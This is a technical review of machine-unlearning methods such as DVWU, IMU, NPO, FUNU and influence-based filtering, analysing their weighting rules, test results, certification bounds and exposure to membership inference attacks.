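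Publishing the values also creates a privacy risk, according to *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), because each example's value depends on the other examples in the data set. A developer who recalculates values after each deletion therefore has reason to keep them private.

### Weighted gradient ascent

For neural networks, where the Hessian is usually too large to invert, He and colleagues apply the same weights to gradient ascent. They cite Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, for the unweighted method. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of a gradient from the parameters. As a first approximation, the trained parameters therefore equal the initial parameters θ₀ minus the sum of all the gradients, each calculated at θ₀. An example that was in the training data for E epochs contributed E of these gradients, so the developer adds them back:

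$$\theta^{-}=\theta+\frac{\eta E}{b}\,\nabla \ell(\theta_0;z)$$

Here η is the learning rate and b is the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. If η is 0.01, E is 5 and b is 50, unlearning adds 0.001 times the gradient.

The approximation ignores how each training step changes the gradients of all later steps. Removing those effects too would take at least 1/b of the original training computation, which is still a lot for one example. Thudi and colleagues estimated the resulting error for image classifiers and found that it grew almost linearly with the number of training steps.

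The value-weighted version multiplies each deleted example's gradient by its weight:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+s\sum_{i\in F_t}v_i\,\nabla \ell(\theta_{t-1};z_i)$$

where s is the step size. Neither version uses the retain set, so nothing in the update protects the model's other predictions. Repeated steps at full weight can therefore do a lot of damage. DVWU's weights make the steps smaller, particularly for helpful examples.

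He and colleagues also suggest using the weights with SISA, by solving the weighted training problem within the shard that contains the deleted examples, but they leave this for others to try. In the weighted problem, an example with a weight of 0.05 would keep 95% of its contribution to the training loss. SISA would then no longer be exact, and the developer would have to train on the deleted record again.

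### Accuracy in the tests

He and colleagues tested the Newton version with two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine with a smoothed loss. They used six synthetic data sets and two real ones. Give Me Some Credit comes from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, and Default of Credit Card Clients is a public data set about missed payments. Each test consisted of 15 rounds of 1,000 random deletions, and they ran it 100 times. They compared DVWU with four alternatives:

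- **Retraining** trains a new model on the remaining data.
- **Newton** takes the same step as DVWU but gives every deleted example a weight of 1.
- **Influence** takes a similar step with an inverse Hessian that the developer has calculated in advance.
- **Gradient ascent** adds back the gradients of the deleted examples without using a Hessian.

The results depended heavily on the type of data value. With nearest-neighbour Shapley values, static or dynamic, DVWU was more accurate than all the alternatives on Give Me Some Credit for both linear classifiers. With leave-one-out values and the support vector machine, it was only about as accurate as the alternatives.

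He and colleagues used two of the synthetic data sets to test different amounts of noise. More noise made every method less accurate, but DVWU with nearest-neighbour values remained the most accurate. They also report better results for DVWU than for the alternatives on a synthetic data set with unbalanced classes.

The weak results for leave-one-out values are consistent with *Scalability vs. Utility*, in which Jia and colleagues found that methods based on Shapley values often outperform those based on leave-one-out values. The weighting rule may explain why. If most leave-one-out values are exactly zero, DVWU barely changes the model, so its accuracy stays close to where it started. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found that random deletion usually has little effect on a retrained linear model either, so the two methods would end up with similar accuracy.

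That finding also makes the advantage of nearest-neighbour values harder to explain as preserved accuracy, because if random deletion does little harm, there is little loss to prevent. A more likely explanation is that DVWU cleans the data. If ten of 100 training examples are mislabelled and half of the 100 are deleted at random, retraining leaves, on average, 45 correct examples and five mislabelled ones, so the share of errors is still 10%. If the data values identify every mislabelled example and give the correct ones weights close to zero, DVWU removes the influence of the five deleted errors but keeps nearly all the influence of the 90 correct examples. Errors then make up about 5 of 95, or 5.3%.

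This would explain why DVWU can beat retraining and why it does well on noisy data. It also means the extra accuracy comes partly from examples that people asked to delete, so a model that beats retraining in this way has missed its target. The advantage could be smaller on new data if the developer calculated the values on the same test cases used to measure accuracy.

He and colleagues tested neural networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Accuracy fell steadily and substantially with unweighted gradient ascent as the deletions continued. Both value-weighted versions they tested stayed stable and in some cases were slightly more accurate than retraining.

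The most striking difference in the tests is between weighted and unweighted gradient ascent, but smaller steps alone might explain part of it. Gradient ascent is also a weak baseline, as Cadet and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 showed.

### Running time

He and colleagues report these running times, presumably in seconds, for output perturbation on three synthetic data sets. "LR" is logistic regression and "SVM" is support vector machine. The last two rows show DVWU with static nearest-neighbour and static leave-one-out values.

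| Method | sy1, LR | sy1, SVM | sy4, LR | sy4, SVM | sy5, LR | sy5, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0176 | 0.3559 | 0.0221 | 0.3734 | 0.0426 | 0.7901 |
| Newton | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| Influence | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| DVWU, nearest-neighbour | 0.0053 | 0.0052 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
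| DVWU, leave-one-out | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |

DVWU with nearest-neighbour values is 3.3 times as fast as retraining for logistic regression on the first data set and about 149 times as fast for the support vector machine on the last. The speedup differs almost entirely because retraining takes longer for the support vector machine and for larger data sets, while DVWU's time hardly changes. DVWU takes 8% to 18% longer than the unweighted Newton step. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra multiplications by the weights, which take more time than DVWU saves by skipping examples with a weight of 0. Influence is about ten times as fast as DVWU for the support vector machine and about 26 times as fast for logistic regression, because it inverts the Hessian in advance.

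The times in the DVWU rows almost certainly exclude calculating the data values. They are nearly identical, although nearest-neighbour and leave-one-out values require very different calculations, and they exceed Newton's time by less than a thousandth of a second. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) reports that valuing the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, each described by 2,048 numbers, took 0.78 seconds per test case, or 0.23 seconds with an approximate method. At the slower rate, 1,000 test cases would take 13 minutes. The synthetic data sets are probably easier to process, but even one second of valuation would be almost 200 times as long as a DVWU update.

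Computing exact leave-one-out values can take even longer. Fifteen rounds of 1,000 deletions require more than 15,000 training examples. Retraining the logistic regression once without each example, at 0.0176 seconds per model, would take more than four minutes. An influence estimate would be much faster.

With static values, a developer can do the valuation before any request arrives and spread the time it takes over many rounds. On the first data set, each logistic-regression update saves 0.0123 seconds compared with retraining, so 82 updates would make up for one second of valuation. Dynamic valuation repeats the work every round, so each recalculation would have to take less than 0.0123 seconds for DVWU to remain faster than retraining. For the support vector machine on the last data set, the limit is higher, at 0.78 seconds.

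The table omits the dynamic variants, so it can't show whether they meet these limits. For neural networks, He and colleagues report that DVWU takes much less time than retraining and about as much as ordinary gradient ascent.

### Missing tests

He and colleagues measure accuracy, running time and the gradient residual, but do not run a membership inference attack. The residual sums the gradients of all the remaining examples into a single number for the whole model, so it can't show whether an attacker could still recognize a particular deleted example. An attack would be most informative for the most valuable examples, since these get the smallest positive weights and the weakest updates.

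DVWU's tests delete examples at random, but people who ask for deletion may differ systematically from those who don't. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes experiments on CIFAR-10 that vary the order of requests for this reason. They compare random order with ordering by Shapley value, by loss, or by how easily a membership inference attack identifies each example. The Shapley values come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, as in DVWU, and the attack uses 500 shadow models. Testing DVWU with the same orderings could show whether it still preserves accuracy when the most valuable examples are deleted first, which would be a harder test of its central claim.

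DVWU also remains untested on large language models, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Because these models have billions of parameters, calculating the gradients, the Hessian and the data values would each take a lot of memory and computation. The gradient-ascent version avoids the Hessian but still needs a value for every training example. A nearest-neighbour classifier could supply values for labelled sentences like those in SST-2, but ordinary training text has no labels for it to predict. A developer would first have to decide which ability of the language model the values should measure.

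## Which other methods treat deleted examples unequally?

DVWU gives helpful examples weak updates to keep the model accurate. Influence-guided Machine Unlearning (IMU), a method for neural networks, does nearly the opposite and unlearns the most influential examples most strongly. Filtering methods skip examples that seem to have had little effect on the model and unlearn the rest as usual.

### How IMU sets its weights

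For each deleted example, IMU estimates how much the loss on the whole forget set would rise if that example had not been in the training data:

$$s_i=g_F^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Here g_F is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian. Apart from a constant factor, this is Koh and Liang's influence function with the forget set as its target. A positive score means that the example helped the model learn the forget set. IMU drops examples with negative scores and weights the others by

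$$w_i=\frac{\sqrt{s_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{s_j}}$$

It then performs gradient ascent on the weighted loss. Three examples with scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 get weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. The square root keeps a single extreme score from dominating the update. Without it, the third weight would be 0.83.

The weights add up to 1, so an example's weight depends on which other deletion requests arrive with it. A single example deleted on its own has a weight of 1, however influential it was.

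To avoid inverting the Hessian of the whole network, IMU calculates the scores from the last layer only. This layer turns the earlier layers' features into an output for each class. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, it has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. IMU also simplifies the Hessian by ignoring interactions between parameters, and it calculates everything from the forget set, so it doesn't need the retain set. The last-layer score is provably close to the full score when the earlier layers have small gradients and interact only weakly with the last one.

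IMU also updates only the last layer, so the earlier layers still compute the features they learned partly from the deleted data.

### Deleting a whole class

The main test deletes one CIFAR-10 class at a time and averages the results over all ten deletions. IMU reached a test accuracy of 93.38%, compared with 72.43% for uniform gradient ascent and 94.41% for the retrained reference. These figures almost certainly cover only the nine remaining classes, because the reference would score much lower if the test set included the deleted class. IMU took 58 seconds, including the time to calculate influence scores, and uniform gradient ascent took 29. In another draft of the same work, IMU's figures for this test are 91.67% and 99 seconds.

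The gap of 21 points may not be due to weighting alone, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Gradient ascent normally updates every layer, and the baseline's listed settings don't restrict it to the last one. The baseline is also set to make five passes over the data, whereas IMU makes three and adds a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero.

IMU's developers also tested what happens when IMU updates more of the network:

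| Layers that IMU updates | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.22% | 92.84% |
| Last layer and block 1 | 0.18% | 89.39% |
| Last layer and blocks 1–2 | 0.13% | 84.05% |
| Last layer and blocks 1–3 | 0.00% | 78.29% |
| All layers | 0.53% | 61.62% |

With all layers included, IMU's accuracy is almost 11 points below that of uniform gradient ascent. A step size that suits the last layer may be too large for the whole network, so this doesn't prove that weighting the examples does harm. But it shows that restricting the update to the last layer accounts for much of IMU's accuracy, and perhaps for all of its advantage. The missing control is uniform gradient ascent on the last layer, with the same penalty and number of passes.

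Comparing different scores comes closer to testing the weights. Test accuracy was 92.89% with weighting by influence, 87.34% with weighting by each example's loss, and 83.16% with weighting by the size of its gradient. If all three versions updated only the last layer, the choice of score matters. The comparison also includes an unweighted row, but it can't serve as the missing control because its figures, including the running time, are identical to those of the original baseline.

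Other results suggest that the exact weights matter little for class deletion. Test accuracy stayed between 92.72% and 92.86% across four ways of converting IMU's influence scores into weights. The weights of individual images also became more similar over successive passes, which brings IMU closer to uniform weighting.

Removing the class may not require most of its images. Unlearning only the most influential 5%, or 250 of the 5,000 images, was enough. Unlearning the top 20% gave a test accuracy of 91.98%, slightly above the 91.22% for all the images. The ablations have no random subset of the same size as a control, so the result could reflect redundancy within the class instead of good selection. Pal and colleagues did find that a random 5% of the documents was enough on WMDP.

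### IMU on random examples and other tasks

IMU's advantage is much smaller when the forget set is random. These are its results for deleting 10% of the training images:

| Data set | Method | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained reference | 94.33% | 94.42% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Original model | 99.47% | 94.61% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform gradient ascent | 99.04% | 92.88% | 31 |
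| CIFAR-10 | IMU | 98.64% | 93.62% | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained reference | 75.71% | 74.24% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Original model | 97.69% | 76.25% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform gradient ascent | 94.42% | 70.37% | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | IMU | 93.55% | 72.15% | 62 |

IMU is better than uniform gradient ascent on both measures, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points, but takes almost twice as long. Neither method comes close to the retrained reference. On CIFAR-100, proper deletion would lower forget accuracy by 22 points, but IMU lowers it by only four. Both methods also leave test accuracy below that of the original model, so the updates damage the model without removing much of what it learned from the deleted images.

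Deleting one person's data is closer to a real request. The developers trained a model to recognize the same pedestrian across different cameras, then made it unlearn one of 751 people. They measured how well it matched photographs of people outside the training data. Mean average precision, a standard score for ranked search results, was 68.50 for the original model, 55.85 after IMU and 4.12 after uniform gradient ascent. Both methods took 43 seconds. Such a large drop after deleting one person suggests that the settings for gradient ascent were far too aggressive. The comparison also includes no numerical measure of forgetting, so the original model would rank first even though it had unlearned nothing.

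On TOFU, gradient ascent reduced the utility score to zero, while IMU scored 0.33 and SimNPO, which does not use influence scores, scored 0.35. IMU suppressed the deleted answers more than SimNPO did, assigning them a probability of 0.09 compared with 0.17. But IMU was much further than SimNPO from a retrained model on PrivLeak, a privacy measure that is zero when a membership inference attack works equally well on the unlearned and retrained models. IMU scored −83 and SimNPO −12.

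### Weights that change as the model forgets

A method can also weight examples unequally without estimating their influence. NPO, one of the baselines in IMU's tests, multiplies the gradient of each deleted example by

$$\frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the correct answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β controls how fast the weight changes. At the start, p equals p₀ and every example has a weight of 1, as in gradient ascent. If β is 1 and an example's probability falls to a quarter of its original value, its weight drops to 0.4. NPO therefore eases off on examples that the model has already largely forgotten and keeps working on the others.

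In the CIFAR-10 class-deletion test, NPO reached a test accuracy of 85.84%, which is 13 points above uniform gradient ascent. Computing its weights requires only the original model's outputs, with no Hessian or evaluation set. But the weights measure how far the model has moved from the original rather than how far it is from the retrained model. A retrained model may still give a typical photograph a high probability, so NPO can push that photograph's probability too low.

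### Skipping examples that have close neighbours

Li, Ye and Hu (2025), in *FUNU*, argue that some deletion requests are unnecessary because the model would hardly change. They give the example of a recommender system in which ten other customers have bought much the same things as Amy, but nobody has bought the same things as Bob. Deleting Amy's record would change little, since the other ten records teach the model the same patterns. FUNU, short for "Filtering UNnecessary Unlearning", looks for requests like Amy's in three steps:

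1. Describe each training example by the features that the original model computes just before its last layer, and measure how similar every pair of examples is.
2. Train a new model for a single pass over the data. Use the examples that it already classifies correctly to decide how similar two examples must be to count as neighbours, and how many neighbours are enough.
3. Skip a requested example if it has enough neighbours of the same class in the data that will remain.

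The last step considers the whole request, so if someone asks to delete two duplicates together, neither counts as a neighbour of the other. FUNU therefore skips a smaller share of requests when they all come from one class. But if the requests for the two duplicates arrive separately, FUNU could skip the first because the second example is still in the training data. It would later unlearn the second, leaving the first one's influence in the model unless the developer also rechecks old requests.

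When Li and colleagues requested deletion of 30, 50 or 100 random images, FUNU skipped about 56% of the requests on average. They then combined FUNU with SISA, which retrains only the parts of the model that the deleted data affected. Running time fell by 24%, much less than the drop in requests, because SISA retrains a part even if only one remaining request affects it. With 30 requests on CIFAR-100, for instance, FUNU did not reduce the number of affected parts.

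To test whether skipping is harmless, they compared a model trained on the skipped and remaining images with one trained only on the remaining images. On CIFAR-10, the first model correctly classified 79.85% of the images requested for deletion, and the second 79.59%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 55.37% and 44.30%. Skipping 95% of the CIFAR-100 requests using another score gave 80.67%, so FUNU was much closer to full deletion than to none. Still, the 11-point gap on CIFAR-100 is a clear trace of images the developer was supposed to delete.

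Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two models' outputs can differ on the skipped examples. Measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, the difference is at most

$$n\left[(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\sqrt{2-2\theta}+\delta\right]$$

Here n is the number of skipped examples and θ is the similarity required of neighbours. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ describe how quickly each model's outputs change with its features, and δ limits how much the two models differ on the remaining data. Raising θ from 0.8 to 0.95 halves the term that depends on similarity, and skipping twice as many examples doubles the whole bound. The proof assumes that the two models compute identical features, but deletion can also change a neural network's features, so the proof leaves out part of the effect it is meant to bound.

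### Skipping examples with low influence

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, filter by estimated influence instead of similarity. The researchers, from Harvard, Apple and University College London, propose a framework that works with any unlearning algorithm. It has five steps:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example.
2. Sort the examples by influence.
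3. Mark a chosen percentage with the lowest influence.
4. Remove the marked examples from both the forget set and the retain set.
5. Run the unlearning algorithm on the examples left in the two sets.

The fourth step saves time in two ways, because many algorithms spend much of their time training on the retain set. Leaving out a retained example only means that the model gets no further training on it, but leaving out a forget-set example means that it is not unlearned.

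Kleiman and colleagues applied the framework to the three highest-ranked algorithms from the 2023 NeurIPS competition, using CIFAR-10. Removing examples from both the forget and retain sets cut execution time by up to about 50%, with little change in accuracy on the full sets. A membership inference attack on the top-ranked algorithm was right 50.9% of the time when the algorithm used the full forget set and 50.7% after they dropped the lowest 60% of examples. For the second-ranked algorithm, the figures were 52.2% and 51.9%. Both differences are well within the margin of error of about one percentage point.

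This is weak evidence that the skipped examples are private. The attack is the kind of simple logistic regression that missed much of the remaining information in Hayes and colleagues' tests. The comparison also has no attack score for a model that had not undergone unlearning. If the attack did little better than guessing on that model too, it couldn't detect a failure to unlearn.

The choice of score is another reason for doubt. In these tests, Kleiman and colleagues measured each example's average influence on a random sample of test images. A mislabelled photograph can have almost no such influence even though the model has memorized it. In their earlier experiments, they retrained models without the lowest-scoring examples, and the models were most accurate on the missing examples when the score was self-influence, which measures an example's effect on the model's prediction for that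 same example. With the best version of self-influence, they could leave out about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with negligible loss.

Filtering also affects some groups more than others. Among the 14,000 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest self-influence, planes, cars, ships and trucks were more common than cats, deer and horses. The researchers suggest that vehicles have distinctive features that are easy to learn. A developer who used this filter would therefore skip more deletion requests for images of vehicles than for images of animals.

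The framework did less well on a 50-class subset of CIFAR-100, where Kleiman and colleagues could drop fewer examples before performance declined. Each class there has 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so each image has fewer substitutes and tends to matter more. Kleiman and colleagues also warn that examples with little individual influence may matter as a group, as duplicates do.

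The reported time saving covers only the unlearning algorithm, not the calculation of influence. Kleiman and colleagues describe this extra work in words. Their standard influence estimate needs additional passes through the model after training. A simpler score based on small gradients adds little time, but the developer has to record it during the original training.

They also compared influence with a simple similarity filter, though not with FUNU. From 500 CIFAR-10 images, they removed 100 by each method and retrained. The retrained model correctly classified nearly all of the removed images chosen for low influence, fewer of those chosen by similarity, and fewest of those chosen at random. This favours influence as a way to find redundant images, but the test is small and does not measure how well an attacker could identify them.

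### Opposite rules for the same example

The methods use different scores, measure them on different data and often turn them into different weights:

| Method | What the score measures | Data used for the score | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVWU | Effect on performance | Evaluation set | Falls as a positive value rises; 1 for harmful examples and 0 for a value of zero |
| IMU | Effect on loss | Forget set | Rises with the score; 0 for negative scores |
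| NPO | Probability of the correct answer, relative to the original model | The deleted example itself | Falls as the probability falls |
| FUNU | Number of close neighbours | Remaining examples of the same class | 0 if there are enough neighbours, otherwise 1 |
| Kleiman and colleagues | Effect on predictions | Sample of the test set | 0 for the lowest-scoring examples, otherwise 1 |

DVWU and IMU disagree most about examples with large effects. Take a forget set of three examples from the earlier illustration of DVWU's weights and suppose, for simplicity, that IMU gives them the same scores:

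| Deleted example | Score | DVWU weight | IMU weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| Slightly helpful | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Harmful | −0.002 | 1 | 0 |

DVWU barely unlearns the very helpful example, giving it a hundredth of the slightly helpful one's weight. IMU gives it ten times the slightly helpful one's weight. DVWU unlearns the harmful example at full strength, while IMU drops it.

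In practice the scores can differ because DVWU uses an evaluation set and IMU uses the forget set, but they will often mark the same examples as helpful. If a request is to delete all dog photographs, an image that helps the model recognize the other deleted dogs probably also helps it recognize dogs in the evaluation set. The methods conflict because DVWU is designed to keep what valuable examples contributed to the model, while IMU concentrates on removing it.

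Neither method was tested against the other, so the tests can't show which rule is better. For the same reason, a good result for one can't support value-weighted unlearning in general. If IMU's weights help with class deletion, that is evidence for unlearning influential examples more strongly, but DVWU does the opposite with its most helpful examples.

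## Is an example deleted if it is only partly unlearned?

By the usual standard, a model that only partly unlearns a helpful example has not deleted it, unless the remaining data would have taught the model the same thing. The argument has three steps:

1. Deleting an example means making the model match the retrained reference.
2. The retrained reference lacks any benefit that only that example could provide.
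3. A model that keeps the benefit therefore misses the target, even if it is more accurate than the reference.

He and colleagues accept the first step, since they define successful removal as producing a model that is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. The second step is true by definition for leave-one-out values, because a positive value is the drop in performance from retraining without the example. It can be false for Shapley values. The duplicates a and b each have a positive Shapley value, but retraining without one of them does not reduce performance as long as the other remains.

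This exception does little to justify value-weighted unlearning. If the remaining data provide the same benefit, correct unlearning does no harm, so there is no reason to weaken it. If they don't, the accuracy that a weak update preserves comes from data that someone asked to delete.

A developer with a different goal can reasonably reject the first step. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes partial weights for tasks other than privacy, such as making a model fairer or more robust. These tasks call for a better model, which need not match the retrained reference. But He and colleagues motivate DVWU with the right to be forgotten, and they promise to preserve the contribution of valuable data "while still satisfying unlearning requirements".

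### Could noise hide what remains?

The best reply to the argument is that leftover influence doesn't matter if nobody can detect it. Certified unlearning only requires that the published model be hard to distinguish from one retrained without the deleted data, and DVWU could in principle add enough noise to hide any influence a helpful example still has.

However, the same guarantee limits how much benefit the model can keep. It applies to every set of possible models, including the set of models with a test accuracy above 90%. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001, as in He and colleagues' tests, and retraining produces such a model 1% of the time. Certified unlearning can then produce one at most about 2.7% of the time. A certified model can't regularly reach an accuracy that retraining almost never reaches, because someone could then tell from the accuracy that the model hadn't been retrained.

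### A model that has unlearned nothing passes the check

DVWU retrains the model if the gradient residual, the gradient of the loss on the remaining data, exceeds a threshold. If all m examples in the first request have a data value of zero, DVWU leaves the parameters θ unchanged.

The original training minimized the loss on all n examples, so their gradients, including the penalty on large parameters, add up to zero. The gradient on the remaining data must therefore cancel the deleted examples' share:

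$$\nabla L(\theta;D\setminus F)=-\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in F}\bigl(\nabla\ell(\theta;z_i)+\lambda\theta\bigr)$$

Let C be the greatest length that the loss gradient of any single example can have. The penalty term λθ balances the average of these gradients, so its length is also at most C. Each term in the sum is then at most 2C long, which gives

$$\lVert\nabla L(\theta;D\setminus F)\rVert\le\frac{2Cm}{n-m}$$

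DVWU's threshold for the first round is

$$\frac{4\beta C^2m^2}{\lambda^2(n-m)^2}+\frac{4Cm}{n-m}$$

where β limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. The second term alone is twice the largest residual that an untouched model can have, so an untouched model always passes. The derivation doesn't use the data values, which means that a developer who ignored every deletion request would pass too.

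He and colleagues also prove that the residual after DVWU's own updates never exceeds this threshold, so the check can't trigger retraining as long as their theorem's assumptions hold. In their tests, the residual also stayed below a stricter limit, 2Cmt/(n − tm) after t rounds. They calculated this limit for the case where every weight is zero and the model has unlearned nothing, so staying below it is not evidence of unlearning.

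### The extra term in the error bound

Guo and colleagues prove a similar bound for the unweighted Newton step. Their bound, adjusted to the average loss that He and colleagues use, equals the first term of DVWU's threshold. That term is of order m²/n². Weighting adds the second term, which is of order m/n and so shrinks much more slowly as the training set grows.

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* gives the general pattern. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error after K unweighted Newton steps is at most of order

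$$\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{2^K}$$

This is m/n with no steps and m²/n² with one, where m is the number of examples to delete and n is the total. For a request to delete ten of a million examples, these values are 0.00001 and 0.0000000001. DVWU takes a Newton step, but its guarantee improves with more data only as fast as the original model's.

The extra term is not an ordinary approximation error. In least-squares regression, where the full Newton step is exact, the residual after DVWU's first update is

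$$-\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in F}(1-v_i)\bigl(\nabla\ell(\theta;z_i)+\lambda\theta\bigr)$$

An example with weight 1 contributes nothing to this residual, while one with weight 0.005 contributes 99.5% of its gradient. More Newton steps on the remaining data would reduce the residual by removing the influence the weights are meant to preserve.

### How much noise the guarantee requires

Dividing the threshold by λ gives a limit on the distance between DVWU's parameters and the retrained ones. He and colleagues multiply this distance by

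$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

to get the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter. With their settings for ε and δ, the multiplier is about 4.34.

Their first synthetic data set has 30,000 examples, 70% of them for training, so n is 21,000. Each round deletes 1,000 examples, and λ is 0.001. The extra term alone allows a distance of 4C × 1,000/(0.001 × 20,000) = 200C, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 869C in every parameter. For logistic regression on examples whose features have a length of at most 1, Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and β = 1/4. The required noise is then:

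| What the noise must hide | Standard deviation per parameter |
|---|---|
| One deleted example with a weight of 0 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 deleted examples with a weight of 0 | 434 |
| DVWU's extra term for 1,000 deletions | 869 |
| DVWU's full bound for 1,000 deletions | 10.9 million |

These numbers are far larger than the parameters. A logistic regression with all its parameters at zero has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training can't end with a higher loss, and the loss includes the penalty, so the trained parameter vector has a length of at most about 37. Noise with a standard deviation of 869 in each of the model's 20 parameters has a typical length of about 3,900. The noise would determine almost every prediction, so accuracy on this balanced data set would average about 50%.

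DVWU's reported accuracy is much better than that, so it was almost certainly measured on the noise-free copy of the model, which He and colleagues recommend for making predictions. The version of DVWU with noise in the training loss has no noise-free copy. For 15 rounds, the extra term alone requires a random pull on each parameter with a standard deviation of 43C, while the average loss gradient has a length of at most C. He and colleagues report a similar accuracy trend for this version, which suggests that those tests used far less noise than the formula requires.

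The noise-free copy has no guarantee of its own. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) classes Newton steps without noise as non-certified unlearning. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) notes that even a small residual may leak information about the deleted example. If customers can query the noise-free copy, they get answers from a model that the certificate doesn't cover.

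Most of the 10.9 million comes from the first term of the bound, a very cautious worst-case estimate that an unweighted Newton step shares. On handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues calculated bounds from the data that were several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case ones. On a million photographs of scenes, with such data-based bounds and ε = 1, their method could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Useful certificates are therefore possible for unweighted unlearning.

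DVWU could use tighter bounds too, and He and colleagues suggest that their low residuals allow less noise. But a tighter bound can't remove influence that the weights are designed to leave in the model. The noise has to hide that influence, and the amount of noise needed grows with the number of examples that DVWU only partly unlearns.

For a single deleted example, the noise may be tolerable. Hiding one record that hasn't been unlearned at all takes noise with a standard deviation of only 0.41, or a typical length of about 1.9 across all 20 parameters. This is essentially differential privacy, which protects a record whether or not anyone requests its deletion. The reply holds in this case, but all of the protection comes from the noise rather than from unlearning.

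### The retrained model needs noise too

The guarantee for noise added after training also has a gap in its formal statement. He and colleagues compare DVWU's noisy model with a retraining algorithm that returns the exact minimum of the loss, without noise. Let T be the set that contains only this one retrained model. Retraining produces a model in T with probability 1, while DVWU's continuous noise hits that exact point with probability 0. The second inequality in the definition of certified unlearning would then require

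$$1\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta$$

which is false for any useful δ.

The natural repair is to add the same noise to the retrained model, because two noisy models with nearby centres can be hard to tell apart, while a noisy model is easy to tell from a fixed one. Guo and colleagues include the random term in the loss for both the original training and the retraining, as does the version of DVWU with noise in the loss. The repaired guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it compares DVWU with a retrained model that the developer has also made worse by adding noise.

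### Skipping examples that hardly matter

Giving an example a weight of zero is consistent with the retraining standard if retraining without that example would give nearly the same model, including the same prediction for that example. Kleiman and colleagues defend their filter on these grounds, arguing that the model never learned much from the examples the filter skips.

They also prove that, for smooth, strictly convex losses, one can estimate a skipped group's effect on test loss by adding up the estimated influences of its members. The error is at most proportional to the square of the group's share of the training data. If 1,000 skipped examples each change the test loss by 0.00001 in the same direction, together they change it by about 0.01. A developer therefore needs to limit the total influence of all the skipped examples as well as the influence of each one.

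Kleiman and colleagues tested the filter with the forgetting score from the NeurIPS competition. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked algorithm scored 0.0191 with the full forget set and 0.0213 after they dropped the 60% of examples with the lowest influence. The standard errors were 0.0015 and 0.0020, so skipping those examples did no measurable harm. But they used only 20 pairs of models, compared with 512 in the competition. With 20 models of each kind, an estimated error rate can change only in steps of five percentage points, so small differences are hard to detect.

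They also deleted whole classes. After they skipped the 60% of examples with the lowest influence, the model still classified none of the deleted class correctly, just as a model retrained without that class would. Average running time fell from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds.

These results support skipping examples that have little effect on the model, but not giving small weights to helpful examples, as DVWU does because losing them would change the model's performance. DVWU's rule for examples with a value of zero is closer to Kleiman and colleagues' filter. But the model may still have memorized such an example, like the cat photograph labelled "chair".

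### Are valuable examples easier to identify?

In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) found that membership inference attacks work much better on examples with high data values. They calculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values, the kind that worked best with DVWU, for three image collections and trained a ResNet-18 classifier on each. They then compared the 10,000 training images with the highest values to the 10,000 with the lowest.

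Their main attack measures how far an image lies from the model's decision boundary by changing the image in small steps until the model assigns it to another class. It treats a large distance as a sign that the image was in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack identified 10.2 times as many high-value images as low-value ones on CIFAR-10, and 27.9 times as many on Tiny-ImageNet.

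Three other attacks, based on the model's confidence or on how it spreads probability over the classes, also became steadily more successful as data value rose. The pattern held for two other image classifiers and for a data set of shopping records. Wen and colleagues found no such pattern for attacks that reconstruct training images or infer sensitive attributes, so their evidence applies specifically to membership inference.

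The size of the difference should be interpreted with some caution, because these attacks don't estimate what a model would output for each example if it hadn't been trained on it. High-value images tended to have low losses and to lie far from the decision boundary, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that they are representative and easy to learn. Unseen images of the same kind would probably get similar attack scores. The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all unseen images, so the rate could be much higher among the easy ones. A test that used high-value unseen images as the comparison group, or a separate rule for each example, would show how much of the difference is real exposure.

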